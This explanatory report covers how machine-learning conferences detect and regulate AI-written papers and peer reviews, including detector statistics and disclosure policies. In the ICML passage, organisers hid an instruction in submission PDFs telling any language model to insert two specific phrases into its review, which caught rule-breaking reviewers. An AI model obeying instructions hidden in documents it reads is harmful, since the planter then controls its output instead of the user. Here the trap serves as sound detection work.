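Most authors who use AI heavily don't disclose it, so estimates of AI use depend on software that detects AI-generated text. The company Pangram scanned the submissions to ICLR 2026 with its detector and classed 1% of 19,490 papers as fully AI-generated and 9% as more than half AI-generated, according to a summary of Nature's *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI*. Plagiarism Today reported in *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) that humans had written all or most of 61% of the papers.

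The chairs of the NeurIPS position-paper track (2026) used the same company's detector and found much higher rates. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new experiments. For comparison, the chairs ran the detector on NeurIPS's track for datasets and evaluations and on papers accepted at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

| Papers | At least half of the text flagged | All of the text flagged |
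|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets and evaluations, 2026 | 43.7% | 2.1% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The detector flagged none of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and this suggests that false alarms are rare. But the estimates depend on the detector's settings. By default it classifies windows of 250 to 350 words, and a few AI-written sentences may cause it to flag a whole window. When the chairs switched to windows of about 100 words, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The increase from 2025 to 2026 is more reliable than either year's estimate, because the chairs used the same settings for both years.

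A text detector also can't show who did the research. A scientist may ask a chatbot to write up their own experiments, and a person may rewrite a paper whose experiments came entirely from a machine. These figures therefore don't measure how many submissions came from systems like The AI Scientist.

In August 2026, Nihar Shah, a journal editor who had earlier worked on the planted-error test of human referees, picked ten submissions to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that were heading for rejection without review and invited their authors to discuss them. One withdrew, one was too busy and one missed the meeting, so Shah discussed the other seven papers with their authors.

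Shah asked about technical details and about basics such as the problem setting and the reported results. Three papers' authors could not answer even the basic questions, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Shah also found a major error in one paper's main conclusion, and its author admitted the error. The journal rejected all ten papers.

Such an interview checks whether anyone responsible for the paper understands it, which a manuscript cannot show. People who submitted a paper by The AI Scientist without studying its code would probably struggle too. However, failing the interview does not prove that AI wrote the paper, and ten papers already facing rejection cannot show how common the problem is.

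### What authors must disclose

None of the main conferences covered below bans AI from research altogether. Their rules mostly hold human authors responsible for whatever the AI produced.

The main track handbook for NeurIPS (2026) states that agents and language models cannot be authors, because authors take responsibility for the work. Authors must describe their use of AI if it is an important or unusual part of the method, but they don't have to if it only helped with editing or basic code. Invented citations break the conference's code of conduct.

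NeurIPS set a stricter rule for position papers, requiring humans to write them and allowing AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs argued that AI-generated text can drift from what the authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it. Out of 969 submissions, they rejected 178 (18.4%) without review and asked for evidence of compliance from another 123 (12.7%). Authors could provide a version history showing that the substance of the paper existed before the AI edits.

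The chairs rejected 77 papers solely because the detector gave them scores of 0.9 or more. They rejected another 79 based on a score of at least 0.8 and other evidence, such as an author who had submitted several solo papers or had another paper rejected in the same way. The remaining 22 papers had scores of at least 0.5 and authors who had denied using AI or had not declared it.

ICLR puts more weight on disclosure. For its 2026 conference, it required authors to disclose any use of language models and held them responsible for the results. After complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews in late 2025, ICLR announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used AI extensively without disclosing it. It used detectors only to flag suspicious papers, and an area chair or senior area chair had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references, before the conference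 acted.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every 2027 paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must disclose whether AI proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. The policy only recommends disclosing AI use for drafting text or editing code. For a paper by The AI Scientist, the authors would have to declare AI use at nearly every stage of the research and would be responsible for any falsehood in the paper.

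ICLR's 2027 author guidelines also limit each author to 20 papers, and to only one if nobody on the author list has published at a major venue in the field. ICLR explains the limits by saying that AI can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify the main claims. About 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. ICLR rejected a quarter of those without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by members of its reviewing committee. It also notes that many papers in this group were excellent.

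Under these rules, a single developer running a future test of The AI Scientist at the main conference could not submit all 37 of v2's write-ups under one name. ICLR also keeps papers online, with their authors' names, if they are withdrawn after the deadline. Readers would therefore see every submission, including the failures, unlike at the 2025 workshop.

### What reviewers may do with AI

At ICLR 2026, AI wrote a much larger share of the reviews than of the papers. Pangram scanned 75,800 reviews and classed 21% as fully AI-generated.

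AI-written reviews make an acceptance harder to interpret. A good score for an AI system's paper may come partly from other language models, whose judgements tend to agree with each other more than with human ones. Conference decisions based partly on AI-written reviews are also a weaker benchmark of human judgement for testing automated reviewers. The developers tested the Automated Reviewer on papers from 2025 and earlier, so the 2026 figure does not apply directly to their results, but it will matter for anyone who repeats the test on newer papers.

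ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* for 2027 allows reviewers limited help from AI. Reviewers who use a language model to write or edit any part of a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. If the submitted review differs substantially from the original assessment, ICLR treats this as misrepresentation and may reject all of the reviewer's own papers.

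ICML 2026 used two policies on language models in reviewing at once, because its community disagreed about which was right. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes Policy A, which prohibited their use, and Policy B, which allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Authors could require Policy A for their own submissions. ICML assigned reviewers to Policy A only if they had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

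Many reviewers broke the rule anyway. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* how the organisers caught them. The organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any language model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. A program picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never use the right pair by accident. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000, and a person checked every flagged review.

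The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because a reviewer representing each paper had broken the rule, and it removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method probably catches only careless reviewers, who give the PDF to a chatbot and copy its answer. A later anonymous survey, described in Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), suggests that they were right. Of the respondents under Policy A, 22.5% admitted to using a language model. If that rate held for everyone under the policy, the 506 people caught would be all the violators only if Policy A covered about 2,250 reviewers. ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers in all.

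The organisers also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies. Reviews under Policy B were 5.5 to 7% longer, but the policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions. These results are evidence about the effect of a ban, not of AI-written reviews, because more than a fifth of the surveyed Policy A reviewers ignored the ban, and Policy B reviewers could use AI for help but were not supposed to let it make the judgement.

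NeurIPS forbids reviewers from giving submissions to any language model it has not approved. In its 2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment, volunteers reviewed some papers without help, some with open-ended access to an approved language model, and some with more structured guidance on how to use it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step, so verifying the proof does not depend on referees' scores.

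If a proof-checking program accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how well it reads. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and decide whether the theorem matters. The check also doesn't settle who deserves credit, because it cannot show whether the main idea came from the AI system, the people using it or someone else's earlier work.

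Most machine-learning papers report experiments, so a proof checker cannot verify their main claims. The nearest equivalent is to rerun the code and see whether the results match. This would catch invented numbers, but it would have missed the worst fault in v2's accepted paper, which was that the code tested the network on expressions from its training set. A rerun would repeat that test and again give an accuracy of about 84%.
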